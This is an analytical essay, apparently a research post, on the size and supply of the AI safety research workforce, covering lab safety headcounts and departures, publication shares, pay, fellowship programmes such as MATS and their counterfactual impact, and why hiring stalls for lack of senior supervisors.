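Longterm Wiki reports that 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 safety researchers left during 2024. If OpenAI replaced none of them, about 16 remained, which is close to McAleese's figure of 15 for the following year. This may be a coincidence, or outsiders' estimates may reflect the low point after the departures, which would help explain why Olson's later figure is so much higher.

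### Reorganisations and departures since then

In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Meta, by contrast, created a small alignment and safety team in 2025 as part of a new organisation to pursue superintelligence. This is the team with 5 FTEs in McAleese's table.

In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team, and the team's leader became "chief futurist". Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller* presents this as another safety team lost to the pressure to release products, while OpenAI called it a "routine reorganization". OpenAI said the team's job was to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. If so, its closure barely affects a count of technical safety researchers, despite the word "alignment" in its name.

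In the same month, at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week (Tech Brew, *One exit after another*, 2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who published a two-page letter warning that the world was in peril. Their reasons varied, so the departures were not a single protest.

A company's ratio also falls when a safety researcher leaves to do safety work elsewhere, even though the field keeps that researcher. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR had this effect. Similarly, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba moved to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in 2026 to lead its work on AI resilience. OpenAI told Future of Life Institute that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year, with AI resilience as a core area.

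Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over safety on September 8, 2026 looks similar, but it very slightly raised the ratio of safety to capabilities staff because Coxon was a capabilities researcher. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and left the industry.

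Lists of departures are a bad way to estimate whether safety teams are shrinking, because the press reports resignations but not ordinary hires. OpenAI went from perhaps 16 safety researchers at the end of 2024 to about 200 safety staff in March 2026. A wider definition of who counts explains part of that rise, but probably not all of it. Departures are better evidence about seniority. When recent graduates replace the people who set a team's direction, the headcount stays the same but the team can supervise less research.

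### Publications as a check

Counting publications provides a check that doesn't depend on team pages. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then had one of Google's language models classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. It clearly fell at Anthropic, which surprised Finke, given the company's reputation.

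The fall at Anthropic might not be real. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program hadn't searched, and Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's product teams might have started publishing more. A blog post and a paper in an index take very different amounts of work, so comparing the three companies' levels is riskier than following one company over time.

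Another commenter raised an objection that seems more serious to me, that companies publish safety research but keep most of the research that improves their best models secret. Counting publications can therefore greatly overstate the share of research that is about safety. Suppose a company publishes half of its 100 safety projects and 5% of its 1,000 capabilities projects, with one paper per project. It then has 50 papers of each kind, so half of its papers are about safety, but only 1 in 11 of its projects is.

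Secrecy matters less across the whole field, since most authors are academics who want to publish. In the newest figures, from 2026, safety papers made up 8.3% of those accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, or one for every 11 other papers. ETO's data gave a share of about 2% for 2018 to 2023. Comparing the two shares doesn't show a trend, because ETO covered AI articles of all kinds, while the conference tally covered only selective venues and used a different classifier.

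The "others" also include many papers that aren't about capabilities, such as those that apply existing methods to medicine or physics, or prove theorems with no direct use. So the ratio of safety to capabilities papers at these conferences must be higher than 1 to 11. This is evidence about what academics work on, and we can infer very little from it about how OpenAI or Anthropic divide their staff.

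### Pay, and moves between the two sides

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir divides this by the 5,300 people employed on the last day of the quarter to get $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year. Because the company was growing, its average headcount during the quarter was lower, and the true cost per person was somewhat higher.

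Much of Anthropic's pay is in stock, which independent safety organisations can't offer. Stock-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase in Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of the year, and cash for $510 million, according to EconoTimes. METR's top advertised salary of $503,000 is less than half of Anthropic's average cost per employee, and METR pays unusually well for a nonprofit. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic's figure includes stock and benefits. Still, a researcher who chooses an independent safety organisation over a frontier company probably gives up a lot of money.

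Whether capabilities researchers earn more than safety researchers at the same company is a separate question, which a company-wide average can't answer. The comparison requires pay data, including stock, for people at the same level of seniority in the same city. Medians are safer than averages because a few very large packages can distort an average. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta reportedly recruited with a package worth more than $1 billion. One such package would make average capabilities pay look enormous even if most of the researcher's colleagues earned the same as safety staff.

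People move between safety and capabilities work in both directions. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who led its assessment of catastrophic risks, to a project on AI reasoning. A month later John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led the training behind ChatGPT, left for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment. Two cases are too few to show which direction is more common.

To estimate how many researchers switch between safety and capabilities, one could take everyone who wrote a paper in either field at a company in 2024 and look up what they work on two years later. The switching rates could wrongly suggest that safety is losing people, because the groups differ so much in size. In an invented example, 15 of 100 safety researchers move to capabilities and 30 of 1,000 capabilities researchers move to safety. Safety gains 15 people overall, even though safety researchers are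 five times as likely to switch.

### "Safety is part of everyone's job"

Companies usually respond to low headcounts by saying that safety work is spread across many teams, so counting people with "safety" in their job title misses most of it. OpenAI said this when it dissolved the Superalignment team. The argument has some merit. If 1,000 engineers each spend 10% of their time making models safer, they contribute 100 FTEs that don't appear on any team page, which is more than McAleese's total for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

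But a company could give the same reply if those engineers spent only 1% of their time on safety, which comes to 10 FTEs. The reply also encourages a broad definition of safety work, since engineers who make a product more reliable can easily describe that as safety. And dispersed safety work may be the first to be cut when a deadline approaches, because the engineers' managers are responsible for products.

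Companies also describe their safety work differently depending on who will read it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down in its filing how much it would give up for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company to investors. A company has the opposite incentive when it writes a recruitment page for safety researchers. A number that appears in both the filing and the recruitment page, under the same definition, would be more believable than either description.

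Companies could test their own reply with fairly little effort by publishing FTEs by function and, separately, the compute used for safety experiments. They would define each function in writing and divide the time of people in mixed jobs between functions. Publishing these figures every six months would show whether safety keeps up when the company doubles in size. Chan and colleagues include researcher headcount and the distribution of compute among the measures they want companies to track, and think outsiders can start estimating both from public sources.

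An outside auditor could pick 50 of the 1,000 engineers at random and review a month of their work, rather than track every engineer's hours. Suppose the auditor finds that the sampled engineers spend an average of 10% of their time on safety, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error is then $15/\sqrt{50} \approx 2.1$ points, and the 95% range for the whole group is roughly 60 to 140 FTEs. That is imprecise, but easily good enough to tell 100 FTEs from 10.

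When a company dissolves a safety team, outsiders can use papers and project credits to check what its former members work on. If OpenAI really integrated the Superalignment researchers who stayed, their later work should still mostly concern safety. If most of them now work on making models more capable, the company has moved safety staff into capabilities, and the ratio should reflect that however OpenAI describes the reorganisation.

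## How to judge what training programmes add to the supply

Training programmes are meant to bring more researchers into the field, and the best-known one reports that about 80% of its alumni work on safety. Counting all of those alumni as researchers the programme added would overstate its effect, because some would have found the same work anyway and others took jobs that somebody equally good would have filled.

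### From introductory course to fellowship

Newcomers usually take an introductory course, do a small project with a mentor, and then compete for a full-time fellowship before applying for jobs. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts dozens of programmes in this order. BlueDot's courses are near the bottom because they take people with little background. SPAR, which offers mentored research projects, and ARENA, which teaches technical skills, are in the middle. MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and Astra, run by the research centre Constellation, are at the top. The order is rough, and one commenter called it "wild" to put SPAR, which is part-time and unpaid, level with a full-time paid programme.

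MATS is the best case to study because it publishes more than most programmes. For its 12-week fellowship in summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 compute budget, housing, meals and a research manager. About three quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. The summer cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage*, part of an unsigned analysis that appears to use MATS's own records.

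In autumn 2026, MATS moved to three cohorts a year. The autumn fellowship lasts 10 weeks. Its stipend is the same, at about $5,000 a month, but its compute budget is twice as large, at $8,000 a month. With 120 fellows in each, three cohorts would train 360 people a year, compared with 240 for two.

AI companies run fellowships too. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Anthropic's fellows get $3,850 a week for four months, about three times MATS's weekly stipend (though MATS also pays for housing). OpenAI scheduled a pilot *Safety Fellowship* to start in September 2026.

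### More fellows than researchers

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) repeats a May 2026 estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes that year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. One year's fellows would outnumber the field's existing technical researchers, who made up about 604 FTEs in September 2025, or perhaps 1,200 including people that count missed.

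The acceptance rates overstate how many people fail to enter the field, because the same people apply to many programmes. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, and recommends polishing the MATS answers because most other fellowships use similar questions. If 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, and each programme has 30 places, every programme accepts 3% of its applicants, but up to 15% of the people get a place.

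The rate also depends on which applicants one counts. MATS made 126 offers in summer 2026, which is 5.7% of the 2,203 people who applied but 15.7% of the 804 who reached the stage where mentors choose.

The number of fellows is puzzling partly because it counts people, while the size of the field is measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Twelve weeks of full-time research is 0.23 FTE. Suppose that 1,000 of 2,250 fellows work full-time for 12 weeks and the other 1,250 give a quarter of their time over the same period (an invented split). Together they do about 300 FTEs of research, half as many as the 604 in the field.

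Some fellows also appear in the total more than once or were already in the field. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Clay looked up 647 participants and alumni of nine advanced fellowships on LinkedIn and found that 12.4% had done another fellowship before and 11.1% did one afterwards. Taking 12.4% off 2,250 leaves about 1,970 newcomers. The true share of repeat fellows is probably higher, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. But even if it were 30%, there would be almost 1,600 newcomers.

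The field's technical staff grows by 20% to 30% a year. If 10% also leave each year (again an invented figure) and are replaced, a field of 604 growing at 20% takes in about 180 people a year, and a field of 1,200 growing at 30% takes in 480. That is room for 9% to 24% of the 1,970 newcomers, so undercounted jobs explain some of the gap, but far from all of it.

The field would have to hire nearly 1,600 people in a year for 80% of the newcomers to get technical jobs. Hiring may well have sped up in 2026, and some fellows go into policy, return to a degree or continue in an extension. Still, most of the 2026 fellows seem very unlikely to be doing full-time technical safety research soon. The high placement rates come from a few prestigious programmes, and short, part-time or remote ones probably place a much smaller share of their participants.

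### What alumni surveys can show

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people replied, or 46%. Of these, 78% were doing alignment work. To find the share among all alumni, let $q$ be the unknown share among those who didn't reply:

$$s = 0.46 \times 0.78 + 0.54\,q$$

If none of the people who didn't answer the survey worked on alignment, $s$ is 36%. If half did, it is 63%, and if all did, it is 90%. The first and last cases are implausible. People who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share was more likely below 78% than above.

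MATS could have narrowed this range with little work by picking 20 of the roughly 85 non-respondents at random and looking up what they did. If 10 of the 20 worked on alignment, the 95% range would be about 28% to 72% for $q$ and 51% to 75% for all alumni.

The 78% also combines the 49% of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment with the 29% who did research independently. Some independent researchers are between jobs or living on short grants, though they may do excellent work. One alum had applied for safety positions for years and found working on such grants too stressful. If we count only people with a job or internship, bounds calculated the same way are 23% and 77%.

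MATS now says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Another MATS announcement limits this to people who graduated before 2025, which makes sense because many later fellows may still have been in the extension. But the claim is hard to assess without knowing how MATS defined safety work or collected the data. If MATS looked up every graduate, 80% is much better evidence than the 2024 survey. If it asked them and half replied, the true share could again be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

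Clay also found a figure of roughly 80% for alumni of several fellowships. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who stayed in the field have more reason to mention it. Clay had no formal definition of safety work either, and described the result as directional.

The unsigned site with the application figures also has a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni. The survey's table shows at least 90% of respondents from most cohorts working at a safety organisation, but the text below it gives the share as "50–80%+". I wouldn't use the survey, because these figures contradict each other and the publisher is anonymous.

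Mentors' opinions are another kind of evidence. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked mentors about 56 scholars, and the mentors thought 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. Mentors know their scholars' work well, but they may be generous, and the figure doesn't show how many scholars actually got offers.

Most other programmes publish less. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, reports only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in safety or security. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term. After the audit was published, ML4Good, which runs introductory training camps, published an assessment with a response rate and full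 costs.

### What would have happened without the programme

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Thomas-Walters splits the question in two: whether the person would have entered the field anyway, and whether the employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good. In symbols, a programme with $N$ fellows adds

$$N\,(p_1 - p_0)(1 - d)$$

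researchers, where $p_1$ is the share of fellows who work on safety some time later, $p_0$ the share who would have done so without the programme, and $d$ the share of the resulting jobs that an equally good person would have filled.

Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows go on to work on safety. If 60 of them would have done so anyway, and half of the other 20 took jobs that somebody equally good would have filled, the programme has added 10 researchers, or one for every eight it placed.

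MATS's survey provides a hint about $p_0$. In it, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters takes this as a sign that the programme may mostly select people who were going to enter the field anyway. That is possible, but someone willing to take part unpaid may still need a mentor to become employable, so the figure is better evidence of how much the stipend matters than of how much the programme achieves.

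In the same survey, 78% of respondents said their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose "probably". People are also bad at judging what they would have done otherwise, especially when they liked the programme.

A somewhat better method is to compare people's later work with the plans they had when they applied. The organisers of BlueDot's 2022 alignment course did this for 342 participants, of whom 18 worked on safety at the start and 123 did by early 2024. Of the 105 who had joined the field, only 20 had shown no interest in a safety career when they applied, and the organisers credited the course with most of these 20. That estimate may still be too high, because ChatGPT came out in the meantime and surely drew some people to AI safety by itself. It could also be too low, since some people with tentative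 plans might have dropped them without the course.

Kidd of MATS disputes that the programme's fellows would do fine elsewhere. Kidd argues that many strong applicants whom MATS rejects can't find better options, and that without such programmes junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. If Kidd is right, applicants who narrowly missed a place should now be doing visibly worse than those who narrowly got one.

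Kidd also says that the main goal of MATS is to get people into safety careers faster, which a count of added researchers leaves out. If the 60 fellows who would have entered anyway do so six months earlier, that adds 30 researcher-years. The 20 who otherwise wouldn't have entered add 100 if each stays for five years (before any deduction for $d$). Faster entry counts for more if one expects only the next few years to matter.

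Estimating $d$ requires asking employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was in the final round and what they would have done if that person hadn't applied. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this.

### Comparing fellows with near misses

Thomas-Walters points out that all 17 programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, but none has published a comparison of its fellows with the people it rejected. Comparing fellows with all rejected applicants would be unfair, because the fellows were stronger to begin with. The proposed alternative, a regression discontinuity design, compares people just above the admission cut-off with people just below it. If the two groups are about equally able, a difference in their later careers comes mostly from the programme.

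The outcome could be whether an applicant is doing full-time safety work 18 months after the admissions decision, which researchers can often learn from public profiles without a survey. They should define full-time safety work in advance and have someone classify each applicant's career without knowing who was admitted.

The design depends on selection being noisy near the cut-off, and it seems to be. In the unsigned analysis of MATS applications (2026), application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts, although the site's summary gives the figure as "at most ~25%". These results suggest that the last person admitted and the first person rejected are hard to tell apart. Applications may still help distinguish strong candidates from hopeless ones, since the data only cover people whom MATS admitted.

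MATS already has a promising comparison group. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 applicants as people they might take, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on the waiting list. Suppose that 80% of those with offers and 60% of those on the list later work on safety. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{126} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{63}} \approx 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

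so the 95% range is about 6 to 34 points. One cohort would be enough to show that MATS had some effect, but not to tell a small effect from a large one. Four cohorts of this size would narrow the range to about 13 to 27 points. Programmes like ARENA, with about 30 participants, or LASR Labs, with 12 to 16, would have to pool their data.

Applicants who narrowly miss out on MATS may get into Astra or the Anthropic programme instead, so this comparison would show what MATS adds when many other fellowships exist. That could be close to zero even if fellowships as a whole added a lot of researchers. Recording which other programmes these applicants joined would help. People who later get in from the waiting list should still be counted in the waiting-list group, since moving them would remove its luckiest or most persistent members.

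A commenter from ML4Good raised a different problem, which is that a programme with 15 places may get most of its impact from the best three participants, and nobody comparable to them is ever rejected. When another reader raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be true. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off is therefore a good guide to whether a programme should expand from 60 places to 70, but not to whether it should exist.

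Another commenter proposed a lottery among the best applicants, which would remove the remaining doubt about whether the groups are equal. Kidd objected that mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, that slightly worse choices would waste their time, and that results would take 6 to 18 months. The objection about mentors seems strong if names are drawn from the whole pool, but it is much weaker if each mentor first lists candidates they rate equally and the lottery decides only among those. Studying past applicants who were narrowly rejected avoids the mentor problem, and it requires no further waiting for cohorts that finished two years ago.

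### Cost per added researcher

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is the most careful public estimate of cost. In the camp, small teams work on a project with a mentor for some weeks. AI Safety Camp commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors were alumni, though the lead author worked independently. Arb studied 101 participants in three virtual camps. After the camp, 21 of them published on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp project. Arb then excluded people with earlier research experience in related fields, leaving 8 whom the camp plausibly moved into safety.

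Arb assumed from this 7.9% that a camp adds 5 to 10 researchers per 100 participants. With a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 per camp, each added researcher costs $6,000 to $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. Arb had no comparison group, so some of the eight may have entered the field without the camp.

Arb also ran a survey, in which 4 respondents called the camp pivotal. If it wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate is 4 in 249, or 1.6%. At that rate, the same budgets work out to about $37,000 to $187,000 per added researcher. Arb considered 1.6% too pessimistic, but the cost per researcher depends heavily on this uncertain percentage.

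In late 2024, Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS scholar at $35,000, which may not include the extension. If three quarters of fellows stay for another nine months at $5,000 a month, their stipends alone add about $34,000 per fellow, averaged over all fellows, so the table also uses $70,000. The numbers of added researchers are assumptions because nobody has measured them.

| Assumption | Added researchers per 100 fellows | Cost of each at $35,000 per fellow | Cost of each at $70,000 per fellow |
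|---|---|---|---|
| All of the 80% who work on safety count | 80 | $44,000 | $88,000 |
| 40% would have entered anyway | 40 | $88,000 | $175,000 |
| 60% would have entered anyway | 20 | $175,000 | $350,000 |
| As above, and half the jobs would have gone to someone equally good | 10 | $350,000 | $700,000 |

AI Safety Camp looks very cheap compared with these costs, but it takes people at an earlier stage, and many of them need further training before anyone will employ them. One alum left a job, did the camp, and then attended two MATS programmes in a row. Both organisations could reasonably count this person as a researcher they added, so a funder who summed their claims would count one researcher twice. The funder can avoid this by estimating the cost of the whole route, adding up what every programme spent on a person.

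These figures exclude the mentors' time, because MATS doesn't pay its mentors. If each of 120 fellows gets four hours of a mentor's time a week for 12 weeks, a cohort uses 5,760 hours, or about three full-time years of work. Many of those hours come from senior researchers who could otherwise supervise junior colleagues or do their own research.

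## How to find where hiring stalls

Employers in AI safety get hundreds of applications for a post and still leave it open for months, possibly because senior researchers' time stays scarce after a fellowship ends. Long vacancies can also have other causes, such as bad selection or a cap on staff numbers, and more training programmes would do little about most of these causes.

### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

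In interviews from 2026, one AI safety organisation reported 670 applications for one post in special projects. As with fellowships, numbers like this overstate the supply because the same people apply many times. If 100 posts get 500 applications each, and each applicant applies for 20 posts, there are 2,500 applicants, or 25 for each post.

Even 25 would be plenty if most of them could do the job. Suppose 20 of the 670 applicants could. (One hiring manager in the same interviews usually found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage.) A quick reading of CVs might let through 16 of those 20 and a tenth of the other 650, leaving 81 people to interview. The employer would then find four out of five interviewees unsuitable and may well conclude that good candidates hardly exist, even though the interviewees include 16 suitable people for one post.

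Reading 670 applications carefully, at five minutes each, would take 56 hours. One interviewee put the actual time at 30 seconds per CV. Recruiters also described applicants whose CVs matched the job advertisement perfectly but who couldn't talk about the listed experience on a call.

A good selection process may also produce no hire. Receiving 670 applications is little better than receiving 10 if the post is for someone who can run a project alone and nearly all the applicants need supervision.

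### A sign for each cause

Each of the usual explanations for a vacancy predicts something different that an employer or an outsider could check.

| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too few supervisors | Posts for independent researchers stay open longest, and junior hires follow soon after each senior hire |
| Poor selection | Rejected applicants later do as well as successful ones, or two assessors rank the same applicants very differently |
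| Cautious employers | Finalists pass every test but get no offer, and the post stays open |
| Lack of money | Employers can't pay people they want, or candidates turn down offers because of the salary |
| Capped headcount | Teams with money and free supervisors hire nobody until the cap changes |

Employers would see most of these signs if they recorded how many applicants reached each stage and why the others dropped out. Suppose an organisation with five posts gives 50 applicants a work test. If 12 pass and only two get offers, the organisation is either cautious or short of supervisors, and it could find out which by asking its managers why they didn't hire the other 10. Pay is the problem if five get offers and four of them take better-paid jobs instead.

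If only one of the 50 passes, suitable people may be scarce, or the test may be bad. The organisation could check the test by giving it to current staff anonymously. If half of them fail, the test probably measures the wrong thing.

### What employers told MATS

Employers mostly blame stalled hiring on a shortage of supervisors. In 23 interviews MATS held in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders said that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money for more. Because employers can't take on anyone who needs much supervision, they rely heavily on references from researchers they trust. Letters from professors count for little because they nearly always call the student brilliant.

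Senior researchers therefore both train juniors and vouch for them. A junior who has never worked with one lacks both the training and the reference, so fellowships are useful partly because they give fellows someone to vouch for them. Some employers told MATS that three months is too short to tell who can work independently. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

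At the large organisations where internal caps on headcount prevented hiring, more applicants or more supervisors would achieve nothing.

Kidd of MATS described the same situation in a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Hiring managers told MATS they had the money and a clear need, but applicants weren't good enough. Fast-growing teams ask whether a new person is worth the extra management and whether that person can soon manage others. Kidd believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports.

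An earlier round of interviews gave more mixed results. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) drew on 31 conversations and sorted researchers into three types. Connectors turn theoretical ideas about AI risk into new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing line. Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful in it, but are best at managing people and projects.

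Safety teams at frontier companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a large backlog of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Few employers wanted Connectors. A small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's ideas and doesn't need a second visionary, and one interviewee said that many of the field's "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas.

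yams and colleagues had set out to check the common claim that the field mainly lacks research leaders, and found it only partly true. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than research insight. By late 2025, the shortage of senior people had become the main finding. That may be a real change, since many organisations had grown past the size at which the founder can supervise everyone. It may also just reflect who answered and what the interviewer asked.

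Employers' forecasts have shifted too. Most technical organisations in the later interviews still wanted Iterators, but expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. Kidd expects Amplifiers to be the most wanted type within a year or two. John Teichman, the interviewer, told a reader that MATS hadn't formally assessed how well the 2024 findings had held up.

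MATS calls the 2025 study a synthesis of impressions, and the study doesn't report how many interviewees mentioned each problem. Employers are also unlikely to blame a vacancy on their own poor selection, though applicants are far more willing to do so. This weakness seems at least as important.

### What experienced applicants describe

The 670 applications came up in interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven leaders and recruiters already in it. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law and government. One of them went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial. Another reached the final interview and found that the interviewer was unfamiliar with their earlier work test.

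Three organisations said they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field, and nine applicants didn't know which of their achievements mattered to employers. One applicant was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count.

There is some evidence that CVs are a poor guide to ability. One organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background did very well. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds on each CV would probably have rejected that candidate.

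These accounts can't show how common the problem is. Most of the professionals came forward after the same interviewers published an article about hiring difficulties, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. Nobody knows whether these professionals would have been good at the jobs, either. As with fellows and near misses, it would help to compare the later work of finalists who got the job with that of finalists who didn't.

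Even good selection loses people when there are few jobs. A comment on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* points out that an employer with 300 to 500 applicants can hire the best one and leave many similar candidates without a job. Some eventually give up and find work elsewhere. Others move from one fellowship to the next, and in the statistics they look like a healthy supply of trainees.

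### Is caution worth an empty post?

Some of these applicants described employers who would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. This preference is easy to defend in a small team, because a weak researcher uses up supervision that everyone else needs, and an employer with no time to train people can't easily repair a mistake. The usual reply is that vacancies also do harm, especially in the view of people who think the next few years matter most.

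A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a good hire adds one unit of value a month, a bad hire costs one unit a month and leaves after six months, and only the next two years count. An employer who is 70% sure of the best current candidate can expect

$$0.7 \times 24 - 0.3 \times 6 = 15 \text{ units}$$

from hiring now. Searching for another three months is slightly better if it raises the chance of a good hire to 80%, because the result is then 15.6. But an eight-month search has to raise the chance above 95% to be worth it.

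The answer changes if mistakes are more expensive. Suppose a bad hire costs five units a month, perhaps because four juniors depend on that person. Hiring now is then worth only 7.8 units, and the eight-month search pays off if it raises the chance above 82%. Long searches therefore make more sense for people who will lead others than for juniors, or for anyone an employer can first take on a short contract. (The applicant with the eight-month process did want a management job, though that hardly excuses an interviewer who hasn't read the file.)

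The calculation leaves out the applicants' time. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, they spend 2,000 hours in total, about a year of full-time work.

### How fast can the field produce supervisors?

If supervision is the limit, the field can grow only about as fast as its number of senior researchers. In a simple model, each senior researcher trains $n$ juniors over $T$ years, and a share $f$ of them become senior. The number of seniors then grows each year by

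$$g = (1 + nf)^{1/T} - 1$$

If each senior trains two juniors over four years and half of them become seniors, each senior produces one more senior. The number of seniors then doubles in four years, which is growth of $2^{1/4} - 1$, or about 19% a year. These inputs are invented because nobody has measured them, but varying them shows which are worth measuring.

| Change from the starting case | Yearly growth in senior researchers |
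|---|---|
| None (two juniors, half become senior, four years) | 19% |
| Four juniors for each senior | 32% |
| All juniors become senior | 32% |
| Training takes two years | 41% |
| One junior for each senior | 11% |
| A quarter of juniors become senior | 11% |
| Training takes eight years | 9% |
| 40% of the original seniors leave over the four years | 12% |
| 40 experienced outsiders join for every 100 seniors over the four years | 24% |

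Training time affects growth the most. Halving it to two years raises growth from 19% to 41%, while doubling the number of juniors or the share who become senior raises it only to 32%. With faster training, a smaller share of juniors would presumably become senior, but that share could fall from 50% to about 21% before growth dropped below 19%.

Larger teams help only if the juniors in them still learn enough. Over four years, a manager with 18 reports adds 0.9 seniors if one in 20 becomes senior, while a manager with two reports adds one if half do. The large team may get far more research done in the meantime, so a company in a hurry could reasonably choose it, but the rest of the field would get fewer supervisors per junior.

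If the number of seniors grew by 19% a year, it would grow more slowly than the field as a whole, which has probably grown by 20% to 30% a year. If a field with 100 seniors and 400 juniors grew by 25% a year in total, and its seniors by 19%, it would have 200 seniors and about 1,020 juniors after four years, or five juniors per senior instead of four. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that applications to MATS grow even faster, by 40% to 70% a year. At 50%, there would be five times as many applicants in four years, but only twice as many people to supervise them. Most applicants would then have a worse chance of getting in, even if they were as good as today's.

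The model also assumes there is a senior job for everyone who is ready for one, which isn't true in academia. In *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013) calculated that an American engineering professor produces 7.8 new PhDs over a career. If the number of professors stays constant, only one of those 7.8, or 12.8%, can take over the professor's post. Discover magazine objected that many graduates don't want to be professors, so producing well over one PhD per professor may be fine.

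The same arithmetic would apply to AI safety if the field stopped growing. A senior researcher who trains two juniors every four years for 24 years trains 12 people, and only one of them could take over the senior position. So a shortage of senior researchers today can become a surplus later, although people who expect AI to transform research within a few years won't worry much about that.

### Research managers

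Some supervision doesn't require a senior researcher. A research manager can plan a project, keep it moving and help junior researchers when they get stuck, while the senior researcher judges the science. If this let each senior supervise three juniors instead of two, growth in the model would rise from 19% to 26%.

Few people seem to want to be research managers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) explains that the job requires management experience and some knowledge of safety research, and that most people who care about AI safety would rather do research themselves. However, good research managers needn't be great researchers, and 80,000 Hours suggests recruiting project managers and executive coaches. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026) proposes that researchers try the work briefly before deciding whether to stay.

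Both pieces base their claim of a shortage at least partly on Kidd's opinion, so they add less to MATS's own evidence than they may seem to, although 80,000 Hours says other leaders in the field agree. Anthropic's interpretability team provides more independent support. According to a comment on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, the forum copy of the 2024 study, the team called managers its most important hire in April 2024 and expected management capacity to limit its growth.

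Organisers of a training programme for non-researchers give a similar account. Employers told them that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five from qualified people. The organisers count deep knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission among the qualifications, and this requirement may create much of the shortage. Employers could test this by hiring some experienced managers who lack that background and seeing how long they take to become useful.

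### Grantmakers, and what looks like a lack of money

Grantmakers decide which people and projects a funder supports. A former grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this full-time for AI safety. The estimate took 20 minutes and could easily be wrong. If these people direct $1 billion a year, each directs roughly $17 million to $33 million on average.

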